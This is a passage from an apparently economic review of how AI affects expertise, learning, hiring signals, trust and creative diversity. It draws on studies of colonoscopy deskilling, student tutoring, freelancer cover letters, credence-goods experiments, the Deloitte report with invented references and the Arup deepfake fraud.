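Researchers could test much of this disagreement. They could collect old policy proposals whose results are known but which are too obscure for a model to recognise, and give them to AI systems, economists, and economists using AI. They would count how many bad proposals and how many good ones each group opposed, weighting each error by what the policy cost. The second count matters as much as the first, because a group that opposed everything would catch every bad proposal. The economists using AI would be the most interesting group, because they would have to decide when to trust advice that is usually right.

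## Whether workers still acquire and keep expertise

People need expertise to know when to overrule an AI. A profession can lose that expertise if experts' skills fade while a machine does their work, if learners finish their tasks without learning much, or if firms stop hiring people to train. Researchers have run experiments on fading skills and on learning, but they have only hiring data and models to study the effect of reduced hiring, because most people who would have started work in 2023 would not be experts yet.

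### Experts who get out of practice

The best-known evidence of fading skill comes from Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but doctors used it for only some patients. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done in the three months after. According to Zhou's (2025) summary of the study, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

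A fall of six patients in every 100 is large, though the plausible range runs from under two to more than ten. Anything else that changed that winter could also have caused it. The later patients included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but that should have raised the detection rate. Zhou points out that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking or make clear how the centres chose which patients to examine without AI. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, so they seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous growths.

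A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
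|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant gain is the one less experienced doctors made while using AI. Their apparent improvement afterwards disappears once the researchers account for which doctor did each colonoscopy, because the doctors who did most of the later colonoscopies had found more polyps from the start.

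The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when their unaided results fell, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any deskilling may wear off. They cite a study which found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is on. The Polish doctors may thus have lost a habit of looking around, which people can presumably regain faster than knowledge.

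The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. The experienced doctors gained nothing from AI, so they may have largely ignored it and been at little risk of losing skill. The trial excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. Its margin of error is also wide enough to include a fall among experienced doctors from 28 to about 23 percent. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites as reassurance a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. But that study lasted three years, so the doctors' growing experience could have hidden some loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the Polish result as a signal worth testing, which seems about right.

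Airlines met this problem long before hospitals did, and the remedy that American regulators urged on them in 2013 was fairly cheap, since a pilot can practise flying by hand in good weather with a colleague beside her. In hospitals, practice could cost patients more. In pooled trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients with AI and 36.7 percent without, so a hospital that switched the AI off for 100 patients to keep its doctors in practice might miss adenomas in eight of them. (Zhou's own hospital found no benefit from AI, and there the practice would cost nothing.)

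### Students with the answers at hand

The danger for people who are still learning is that AI does the exercises that would have taught them. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Some practised maths with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, which would give them the answers. Others used a version that gave hints but not answers, and the rest practised without AI. All the students then took a test without AI.

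| Practised with | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Test grades, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that gives answers | up 48% | down 17% |
| Chatbot that gives hints | up 127% | about the same |

The hints prevented most of the harm, but according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students who had used them did no better on the test than those who had practised alone. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought both chatbots were very effective.

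The students took the test in the same 90-minute session, so some of them may have understood the material but stopped trying once the chatbot was gone. An experiment with 354 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), gives some support to that idea. One group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then lost it without warning and had to solve three more. They did worse on those three than people who had worked alone throughout, and gave up more often, although a wrong answer carried no penalty. People don't forget how to do fractions while solving 12 problems, so some of what short experiments count as lost learning may be a drop in patience that could pass by the next morning.

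The loss in learning builds up over months, which impatience can't explain. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, used 30 months of school records on 26,811 students in one Chinese county. They compared the change in students' scores after starting to use AI with the change among students who never used it. After six months, AI users' homework scores were 18 percent higher and an assignment took them 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20 percent lower. Their university entrance exam scores fell by 18 percent, but the full drop took about two years to appear, so a one-term trial would have missed most of it. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, also report less study time and less knowledge in a ten-year panel of students' maths work.

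The Chinese students chose when to start using AI, so some may have turned to AI and slipped in exams because they were losing interest in school. But the losses fell mainly on the 81 percent of users who finished their homework faster than even the fastest students without AI. Users who spent as long on homework as students without AI had similar exam results. This suggests the harm came from skipping the work, as it does in Acemoglu and colleagues' model of knowledge collapse. The loss after five months of use shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent by mid-2025, so students or their teachers may be adapting.

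### Programmers and lawyers learning on the job

Employers might accept slower learning in return for faster output, but in one experiment AI slowed programmers' learning without making them significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. In a quiz without AI afterwards, this half averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works.

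The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a programmer most needs to check AI-written code. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. Within the AI group, results depended heavily on what people asked the AI for.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
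| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so some may have learned more because they were more curious. Still, those who had the AI write everything were only two and a half minutes faster than those who asked about concepts. For an employer, saving that time is worth the lost learning only if the programmer won't use Trio again. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to leave people with even less knowledge than their chat assistant did, because programmers using the assistant had to think about the task to write a question.

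In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't observe who used AI, so he looked for a pattern that suggested it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick retries. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users who showed this pattern more strongly by one standard deviation tended to gain about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6 percent of the average gain. He found no significant difference among users who had reached the finals of two elite contests that ban AI. Among finalists in the university contest who had taken up competitive programming in the AI era, those who had shifted further towards the pattern tended to be in higher-scoring teams, though this result is only borderline significant.

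Yao attributes the finalists' result to the contests' qualifying rounds, which also ban AI and so weed out people who let it do their practice, leaving those who use it to practise better. That is plausible, but programmers who are improving for other reasons will also solve more problems at the first attempt, so the result may have little to do with AI. The ordinary users' loss is also small.

The most relevant trial for office work involved patent lawyers. David Autor and colleagues gave some of them AI for three months, then had everyone work without it. The trial covered 133 lawyers at 11 firms, and AI raised the quality of their work by about a third of a standard deviation, according to a newsletter, The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). When everyone worked without AI, senior lawyers who had used it still scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. Juniors who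 had used it did no better on average, but Yao reports that their scores were more often either poor or good. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

The model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* can produce a split like this. Suppose one junior can tell when the AI's draft is wrong and another can't. The first gains more from working on the draft, so she puts in more effort, improves, and judges the next draft better, while the second puts in less effort and falls further behind. How much this matters depends on the profession. A law firm that needs one partner from every ten juniors may do well if three learn faster and seven learn little, but a hospital needs all ten of its new nurses to be competent.

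### AI as a tutor

The strongest results in favour of AI tutors come from tools designed for teaching. In an experiment at Harvard by Kestin and colleagues, first-year physics students learned more in less time with a purpose-built AI tutor than in an active-learning class. Strömberg and colleagues, who describe the experiment, see no conflict with their own findings, since Harvard students are highly motivated and the Chinese teenagers in their study chose their own tools. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), more than 6,000 American middle-school students practised maths on a computer with or without AI support and took a test a week later, which is a better measure of learning than a test in the same session. The think tank FutureEd quotes the paper's lead author, Philip Oreopoulos, as seeing "at least some hints" that AI support was better than none.

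Students also differ in how much they gain from AI. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students’ Higher-Order Thinking?* pools 29 experiments and quasi-experiments and finds an average gain of 0.61 standard deviations. Students who were good at managing their own studies gained 0.86, and those who were bad at it gained 0.28. This supports the claim that AI can speed up learning, but the students who gain most are probably those who would have learned without it.

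Chess gives a more hopeful example. Research by Gaessler and Piezunka, which Yao cites, found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The computer replaced an opponent, so players still had to find their own moves, and they knew they would have to play tournaments without it. Licensing exams give trainee doctors and lawyers a similar reason to learn. Most office workers never sit another exam after they graduate, and they can easily switch from a chatbot that tutors them to one that gives them the answers.

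### Who pays to train a junior

Juniors can catch up later if they learn slowly, but not if nobody hires them. Training often happens only because a senior person needs help. Research by Beane, which Yao cites, found that when surgical robots put the expert surgeon in control of the whole procedure, trainees had less to do and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working.

Rivals can hire the people a firm has trained. In *Training in the Age of AI*, the economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo model the usual way around this externality, in which juniors pay for their own training by doing routine work for less than it is worth. Suppose a law firm trains a junior on these terms (the numbers are invented):

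| Per year | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of her routine work | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Her salary | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Cost of seniors' time spent teaching her | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Firm's gain or loss | $0 | −$80,000 |

Before AI, the firm breaks even on the trainee every year, so it loses nothing if she leaves once she is trained. When AI can do the same routine work for $20,000, her work is worth no more than that to the firm. The firm then loses $80,000 a year while training her and has to recover it by later paying her less than her work is worth, but a rival that spent nothing on training can outbid it. To break even during her training, the firm would have to charge her $10,000 a year to work there. Some people would pay, as they already do for law school, but many couldn't afford to.

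AI can also encourage training if it makes trained lawyers more productive and better paid, because juniors then have more reason to accept low pay or borrow while they train. In Garicano and Rayo's model, training continues if this effect is strong enough to make up for the lost routine work.

In Ide's model, each generation learns by working alongside the one before. A firm that automates its entry-level tasks benefits immediately but bears almost none of the harm decades later, when less skilled workers are teaching the next generation. AI assistants that share experts' knowledge can make up part of the loss in the model, but they can also give junior workers less reason to learn through practice.

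The fall in young people's employment in AI-exposed work fits both models, but it would also fit an ordinary hiring slump. A better test would compare professions by who pays for training. If the models are right, junior hiring should fall less where a government or a professional body covers the cost, or where contracts make trainees repay it if they leave early.

### Why a shortage would take decades to show

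Suppose a profession has 100 experts. Each year 4 percent of them retire and four newly trained people take their place. Then the number of new experts falls by 19 percent, the size of the employment gap among young Americans in exposed occupations, to 3.24 a year. After *t* years the number of experts is

81 + 19 × 0.96^t

| Years after the fall | Experts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 94 |
| 20 | 89 |
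| 30 | 87 |
| Eventually | 81 |

In the first year the profession loses less than one expert, and a couple of people putting off retirement would hide that. If juniors need ten years to become experts, a fall in hiring that began in 2023 doesn't reduce the number of experts until 2033, and by 2043 the profession is only six short. Recovery is just as slow. If the number of new experts went back to four a year after two decades, half the shortfall would remain 17 years later.

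The 19 percent probably overstates AI's effect on hiring, since AI may explain only part of the gap. But the juniors firms do hire may also learn less. If one in ten of them no longer reached expert level, the number of new experts would fall by 27 percent in total, and the profession would eventually shrink by the same proportion. Against that, scarce experts would earn more, which would persuade some to retire later and attract others to the profession.

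### Skills people can afford to lose

People have dropped many skills without much harm. Yaraghi gives the example of programmers who no longer know how to conserve computer memory, and long division is another. The evidence that losing skills does little harm is mostly historical, and people may not notice the cases that went badly. In the harmless cases, the machine was reliable or its failures were easy to see. AI-written code, by contrast, can look fine and still be wrong, and in Shen and Tamkin's experiment the ability to find errors suffered most.

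New skills can also replace old ones. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accounting software, which took over raw calculation and left accountants to look for better bookkeeping and tax strategies. Autor and Thompson's data support this, since accounting clerks' pay rose as computers took over their filing. Translators have fared worse. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that machine translation moved many of them from writing texts to repairing drafts at lower rates, although repairing a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning can be harder than writing a new one. The hours they once spent practising their craft now go into corrections, which better AI may also take over. Rajpal doesn't measure any loss of skill, but the contrast with accounting suggests that new skills make up for the loss of old ones when the remaining work is the harder part of the job and clients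 pay accordingly.

The strongest counterargument is that AI may improve faster than experts retire. This is very likely right about the volume of work. After 20 years, the 89 remaining experts could do the work of 100 if each got 12 percent more done, a gain of less than 0.6 percent a year. The customer service agents in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study gained more than that within months of getting their AI assistant.

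AI may also be better than the experts it replaces. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, doctors scored 74 percent without GPT-4 and 76 percent with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. On a task like that, some loss of doctors' skill would matter little. But the trial used written cases, so somebody had already examined the patient and decided which symptoms to write down. A shortage of experts may never do much damage if AI takes over that work too. But if AI stops improving while hard cases still need people, a profession that has spent 20 years training too few experts will need decades to recover.

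## Whether employers, colleagues and customers can still trust what they read

People who lack the expertise or time to check a piece of work have to decide whether to trust whoever produced it. Suppose a shop owner hires an accountant to prepare her tax return. A second accountant would charge $200 to check it, and a serious mistake would cost her $5,000. If one return in 100 contains such a mistake, skipping the check saves her $200 and costs her $50 on average, so trust is worth $150 to her. If more than one return in 25 contains one, she should pay for the check.

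Now suppose half of all accountants make a serious mistake in 1 percent of returns, while the other half paste in whatever AI produces and make a serious mistake in 9 percent. The average is 5 percent, so an owner who can't tell them apart pays for a check every time. The careful accountants also lose out, because they can't charge extra for reliability that clients can't see. If being careful takes longer, some will stop bothering or leave the trade. Economists call a market where bad sellers drive out good ones a market for lemons, a problem George Akerlof described in 1970 using second-hand cars.

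### How AI can make a signal worthless

A good seller can escape the problem by sending a costly signal, and Michael Spence's 1973 model explains when that works. Suppose half the programmers who apply for a job are worth $200 to the employer and half $100, and the employer pays what it expects an applicant to be worth. An able programmer quickly sees what the job needs and can write a letter about it in an hour, while a less able one needs most of a day.

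| | Able programmer | Less able programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the employer | $200 | $100 |
| Cost of writing a tailored letter | $30 | $120 |
| Pay minus cost, if she writes one and earns $200 | $170 | $80 |
| Pay if she doesn't write one | $100 | $100 |

Only the able programmer gains by writing, so the letter proves her ability even if the employer learns nothing from its contents. A signal works in this way when

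cost to the able < extra pay < cost to the less able

which here is $30 < $100 < $120. If AI writes the letter for nothing, the second inequality fails. Everyone sends a letter, and the employer can only pay the average, $150. The able programmer is $20 worse off than before and the less able one is $50 better off.

Together they now have $300 instead of $270, because nobody spends $30 on a letter. The economy doesn't necessarily lose when a signal disappears, but it can if employers give jobs to the wrong people or if able programmers leave. An able programmer who could earn $160 elsewhere would have stayed for $170 but won't stay for $150. Once the able programmers have gone, employers will pay only $100.

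AI can also make a signal more expensive without making it less informative. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models applicants who prove their ability through the quality of what they submit. Suppose each page of a portfolio costs a less able applicant $10 and an able one $5. The less able applicant would produce at most 10 pages to earn an extra $100, so the able one has to produce slightly more, for about $50. If AI lowers the costs to $4 and $3 a page, the able applicant has to produce slightly more than 25 pages, for about $75. The employer learns the same thing as before, but the able applicant spends 50% more. In Vaccari's model, an AI company can profit by improving its tool for less able applicants, because able ones then have to buy more help to stay ahead.

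### Freelancers before and after language models

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this kind of signalling in applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers apply with a short proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job post, and click records to measure how long the applicant had spent on it.

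Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting her price by $26, a large amount when the bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to prefer tailored proposals because they took more effort to write, and applicants who made more effort were more likely to complete the job.

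Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for a tailored proposal fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the freelancer would finish the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, launched in April 2023, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of losing the signal, because AI also changed what freelancers could do and what employers wanted to buy. Galdin and Silbert therefore estimated a version of Spence's model using data from before language models. They then simulated the same market without written signals, so employers could choose freelancers based only on price and visible characteristics such as reputation on the site.

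| Outcome | Change when the signal disappears |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of freelancers | down 19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | up 14% |
| Average wages | down 5% |
| Share of posted jobs filled | down 1.5% |
| Freelancers' surplus | down 4% |
| Employers' surplus | up less than 1% |
| Total surplus | down 1% |

Total surplus is what the work is worth to employers minus what it costs freelancers to apply for it and do it. The most able freelancers lose work partly because employers have little else to judge them by. Visible characteristics account for only about 3 percent of the variation in ability. Able freelancers also tend to have somewhat higher costs, perhaps because they have better uses for their time, so they do badly when freelancers compete on price.

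### Why hiring the wrong person cost so little

Suppose an employer wants a website and two freelancers apply. Hiring one instead of the other may matter a great deal to them but barely affect the total.

| | Able freelancer | Less able freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the website to the employer | $300 | $250 |
| Price | $170 | $120 |
| Cost to the freelancer of doing the work | $150 | $105 |
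| Cost of writing the proposal | $2 | $0 |
| Employer's gain | $130 | $130 |
| Freelancer's gain | $18 | $15 |
| Total gain | $148 | $145 |

If AI-written proposals lead the employer to pick the second freelancer, the first loses the whole job, but the economy loses only $3. The loss is small because the employer pays less for the worse website and is no worse off, the less able freelancer gives up less to do the work, and nobody spends time on proposals. Since only some jobs go to a different freelancer, the loss across the whole market is even smaller.

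The simulation is probably a poor guide to jobs where a bad hire does more damage than losing a website's owner some customers. A bad finance director, for example, could ruin a company. Galdin and Silbert also assume that everyone's ability stays the same. If being good at the work no longer helps people get it, fewer of them will spend years becoming good, and that loss would come on top of the 1 percent. But real employers can look for other signals, which the simulation rules out.

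### What employers looked at instead

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied what employers on the same site actually did. Their data cover 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. Only freelancers on the more expensive membership plans could use the site's AI tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it.

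Among freelancers who used the tool, the tailoring of letters improved by 1.31 standard deviations on a measure of shared keywords. Those who had written the most generic letters improved the most. The link between a tailored letter and a callback (a private message from the employer) then fell by 52 percent. It weakened even for letters that the tool had not written, so applicants who still tailored their own letters got less credit because other people used AI, though some of these letters may have been written with ChatGPT. Experienced employers reacted more strongly than new ones.

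Employers relied more on applicants' track records. The site calculates a reputation score from each freelancer's past reviews, and the link between that score and callbacks strengthened by 22 percent. This disadvantages newcomers, who have no reviews yet.

However, Cui and colleagues found no change in the total number of interviews, hires or completed jobs, or in wages, which fell 5 percent in Galdin and Silbert's simulation. One reason for the difference may be that the tool wrote only about 17 percent of letters after its launch, while the simulation removes the signal completely. The data also end five months after the launch. And totals can hold steady while different people get the jobs, a change that Galdin and Silbert found to be large. The steady number of completed jobs is mild evidence that employers weren't choosing much worse people, at least by the site's low bar for success.

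Most freelancers sent the AI's draft almost unchanged, but the same freelancer was more likely to get an offer when she spent more time editing. She may have edited more when the job suited her particularly well, so the editing may not fully explain the difference.

### When a manager knows that AI did the work

Managers inside a firm can often tell who has used AI, unlike the employers on Freelancer.com, and that creates a different problem. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments that Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and a colleague published in The Leadership Quarterly. Workers wrote a social media post and reported how long it had taken them. In the first study, 392 managers didn't see the posts and learned only whether detection software had classified each one as the worker's own, AI-written or plagiarised.

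Each manager then chose whether to rely on the worker's reported time or pay to check it. Managers earned $1.50 for relying on an honest report, nothing for relying on an exaggerated one and $1.00 for checking. The probability that a manager relied on the report was 68 percent when the worker had written the post herself, 24 percent when AI had written it and 11 percent when she had copied it from someone else.

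Because of the payoffs, the drop may exaggerate how much less managers trusted AI users. A manager who cares only about the money should rely on a report if it is more than two-thirds likely to be honest. A manager who thought 70 percent of ordinary workers and 60 percent of AI users were honest would always rely on the first group and never on the second. So the fall from 68 to 24 percent doesn't mean managers thought most AI users were dishonest.

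Some of the suspicion may also have been reasonable. A worker whose post took two minutes has more room to exaggerate than one whose post took 20. The managers were judging a claim about time, and they might have trusted the post itself more if they had read it. Still, managers would check 76 of every 100 reports from AI users, compared with 32 of every 100 from the others, and the extra checking would use up some of the time that AI saves.

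The penalty persisted when managers used AI themselves and when the task was unimportant. According to בליזובסקי (2026), in *מחקר*, it also persisted when the organisation merely allowed AI, and stopped being statistically significant only when the organisation explicitly encouraged its use. Even then, a smaller penalty could remain. One of the six studies asked academic supervisors about real work by their graduate students instead of using a laboratory game.

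Staff have a reason to hide their use of AI if they expect to lose trust by admitting it. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which people lost others' trust by admitting they had used AI. A summary from the University of Arizona, where the researchers work, adds that getting caught later does even more damage. If a worker would lose 10 points of trust by admitting it and 20 by getting caught, she will hide it whenever she thinks the chance of getting caught is below half. A firm that punishes honesty about AI will therefore know less about which work needs checking.

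Managers lose trust too when they use AI. In a survey described in the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, 83 percent of employees thought a supervisor was sincere when AI had helped only a little with a message, compared with 40 to 52 percent when AI had done much of the writing. A note congratulating a team shows that the manager spent time thinking about them, and AI removes that evidence even if it improves the note.

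These reactions may soften as AI becomes an ordinary tool, much as nobody now thinks less of an accountant for using a spreadsheet. But managers who use AI themselves still penalize others for using it, which suggests that familiarity alone won't remove the penalty.

### Invented references and faked colleagues

Misplaced trust can cost more than suspicion. In July 2025 the Australian government published a report, for which it had paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000, on a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who break welfare rules. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited academic work that didn't exist, including a book attributed to a professor he knew, on a subject outside her field. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee and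 issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of generative AI.

The government department said that the report's recommendations still stood, so the direct loss may have been small. The case is more informative about the signals readers rely on. Officials normally take a long list of references as evidence that the authors have read them, and a client seldom looks them up. Rudge noticed because he knew the field. Software can now check in seconds that references exist, but checking that a real source supports the claim still takes a reader who understands both.

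Fraudsters who use AI often copy a person's face or voice. In early 2024 an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which the finance director and the other colleagues were all AI fakes. Until recently, such a call would have been a sensible way to check a suspicious email.

It is hard to tell how much fraud AI has added. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion of reported losses in 2024, a third more than in 2023, although the number of complaints fell from about 880,000 to 860,000. The average loss per complaint rose from about $14,000 to $19,000. More convincing scams would raise the average, but so would criminals choosing richer victims. The totals also don't separate scams that used AI from the rest, and they leave out victims who never complained.

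Stolen money is mostly a transfer from victim to fraudster, however badly the victim suffers. The economy loses the work fraudsters could have done instead, and the time and money everyone else spends on precautions. It also loses the honest deals that people turn down because they look like scams, though nobody records those.

### Advice that the buyer can't judge

Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer may never find out whether it was needed, as with an expensive medical treatment. Buyers of such services depend on trust more than most. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports experiments in which people bought a repair from an expert that was either a human or a language model.

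Each buyer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the expert could tell which. The expert could provide a cheap treatment, which cost the expert 2 and fixed only small problems, or an expensive one, which cost 6 and fixed both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, who could instead stay away and keep 1.6.

If the expert always picks the right treatment, the average gain per buyer is 10 − 4 = 6, shared between buyer and expert. If the expert always gives the cheap treatment, half the problems remain and the gain is 5 − 2 = 3. If the buyer is too suspicious to go at all, the gain is 1.6. In this market, the gain is therefore twice as large when the expert is honest and buyers believe it as when the expert routinely cheats.

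Markets with human experts generally did better than markets with AI experts. The human experts were more honest than pure self-interest would predict, and buyers trusted them more. Without rules that made experts liable for fixing the problem, buyers were less willing to go to an AI expert. Yet AI experts earned substantially more than human ones, at the buyers' expense, so a business could profit from introducing AI that leaves its customers worse off.

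The result reversed in another version of the experiment, where human experts could hand their decisions to AI and choose its goal. Many told it to maximise the combined gains of expert and buyer, and many others told it to maximise their own income. When buyers could see the goal, they favoured the first group, and the market did better than one with only human experts. The improvement disappeared when the goal was hidden.

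The goals disclosed in the experiment were real, but a company could advertise an AI adviser that puts customers first while secretly instructing it to sell the most expensive product. Auditors would need to check such disclosures. Each market also lasted only one round, so experts had no reputation to protect, whereas a local mechanic who cheats risks losing future customers.

### Trust and national income

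Older research suggests that trust matters a great deal to whole economies. In 1997 Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer compared 29 market economies using a survey that asked whether most people can be trusted. Annual growth in income per person was about 0.8 percentage points higher in countries where the share who said yes was 10 points higher. Taken literally, this result implies that if AI caused a 10-point fall in trust, income per person would be nearly 8 percent lower after ten years than without that fall.

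That calculation would be a mistake because countries with high trust also tend to have honest courts, good schools and low corruption, all of which could raise growth by themselves. Prosperity may also make people more trusting. Later researchers have tried to separate cause from effect, for example by studying attitudes that immigrants' descendants inherited, but those attitudes formed over generations. A manager who has stopped believing cover letters may still trust her neighbours as much as before.

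The United States offers another reason for caution. The share of Americans who say that most people can be trusted fell from 46 percent in 1972 to 34 percent in 2018. Knack and Keefer's estimate would imply that this decline lowered annual growth by nearly one percentage point, or around half the country's normal rate. That is a large effect to attribute to distrust, given everything else that changed in those decades.

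A fall in readers' trust is also different from a fall in the trustworthiness of what they read. If half of all reports become unreliable, readers who grow suspicious make better decisions than readers who don't. The harm comes from the unreliable reports and the work of identifying them, and a survey that found lower trust would not measure either.

### Signals that are harder to fake

Employers can replace a cover letter with a supervised test. In Vaccari's model, a work trial is the signal that AI can least imitate. But the average job that Cui and colleagues studied attracted 51 applications, so giving every applicant a half-hour trial would take about 25 hours. That is too much for a $150 website but reasonable for a permanent job that pays $80,000 a year. An employer could test just five finalists, but would still need a way to choose them. In the model, longer trials can even leave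 the employer knowing less, because an AI company may respond by selling to different applicants.

References and reviews cost less, which is presumably why employers on Freelancer.com turned to them first. But if visible records are as weak a guide to ability as Galdin and Silbert estimate, employers who rely on them will often pick the established freelancer over a better one. Beginners then need a record to get the jobs that would give them one, at a time when young people already have trouble getting into AI-exposed work.

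Certification lets one organisation do the checking for many buyers. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested something close to it in a simulated market for AI systems, some of which were bad. Without any information, participants used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Labels showing each system's accuracy, but not its data quality, improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. Even with complete information, participants delegated only about 58 percent of their predictions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time, and lost about a fifth of what they could have earned.

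Liability can work as a signal in Spence's sense. Suppose a consultancy promises to pay a client three times its fee if a report contains an invented reference. A careful firm that makes this mistake in one report out of 100 expects to pay out 3 percent of its fees, while a careless firm that makes it in 20 out of 100 would pay out 60 percent. AI can write the promise for either firm, but it doesn't remove this difference in what they would have to pay. In Erlei's experiments with human experts, liability improved the market, but letting buyers verify which treatment they had received did not. Liability works best for faults that a client can prove, such as a false reference. It works less well for bad judgement, and not at all on a fraudster who will disappear before paying.

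Websites could also charge people to apply. Freelancer.com already rations applications, giving free members six a month and selling 100 for $8.95, or about nine cents each. Suppose a job would earn a freelancer $50 after her costs. An application is worth $10 to someone with a one-in-five chance of getting it and $1 to someone with a one-in-fifty chance, so a $3 fee would put off only the second. But this works only if the employer can later tell them apart through a test or an interview. Otherwise, both have the same chance of getting the job, and the fee just reduces the number of applicants. Three dollars is also a bigger sacrifice for a programmer in Lagos than for one in London, regardless of who is better at the job.

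## Whether new ideas become rarer or more alike

AI may improve an applicant's cover letter, but an employer who reads 50 such letters may find that they all make the same points. Each person's work can get better while everyone's work becomes more alike. Researchers have looked for this effect mostly in short stories and product ideas.

### Better stories that resemble each other

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered AI. Stories by writers who could ask for five ideas scored 8 percent higher for novelty than stories written without AI, and 9 percent higher for usefulness,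 meaning roughly how suitable and publishable they were. The gains were largest for writers who had scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand, and almost zero for those who had scored highest.

The AI-assisted stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser used software that turns a text's meaning into a list of numbers, then measured how close each story was to the average of the others. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The claim that AI cuts diversity by about 10 percent comes from this result, but the percentage is a share of the gap between the most and least typical stories by people who wrote alone. That gap was 8.1 points, and 0.87 is 10.7 percent of it.

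Later work has supported the finding. In *Generative AI and Creativity*, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) reviewed 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found that ideas from people working with AI were less varied, with a large effect of 0.86 standard deviations. However, *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that most research of this kind covers only a few fixed combinations of tasks, people and tools.

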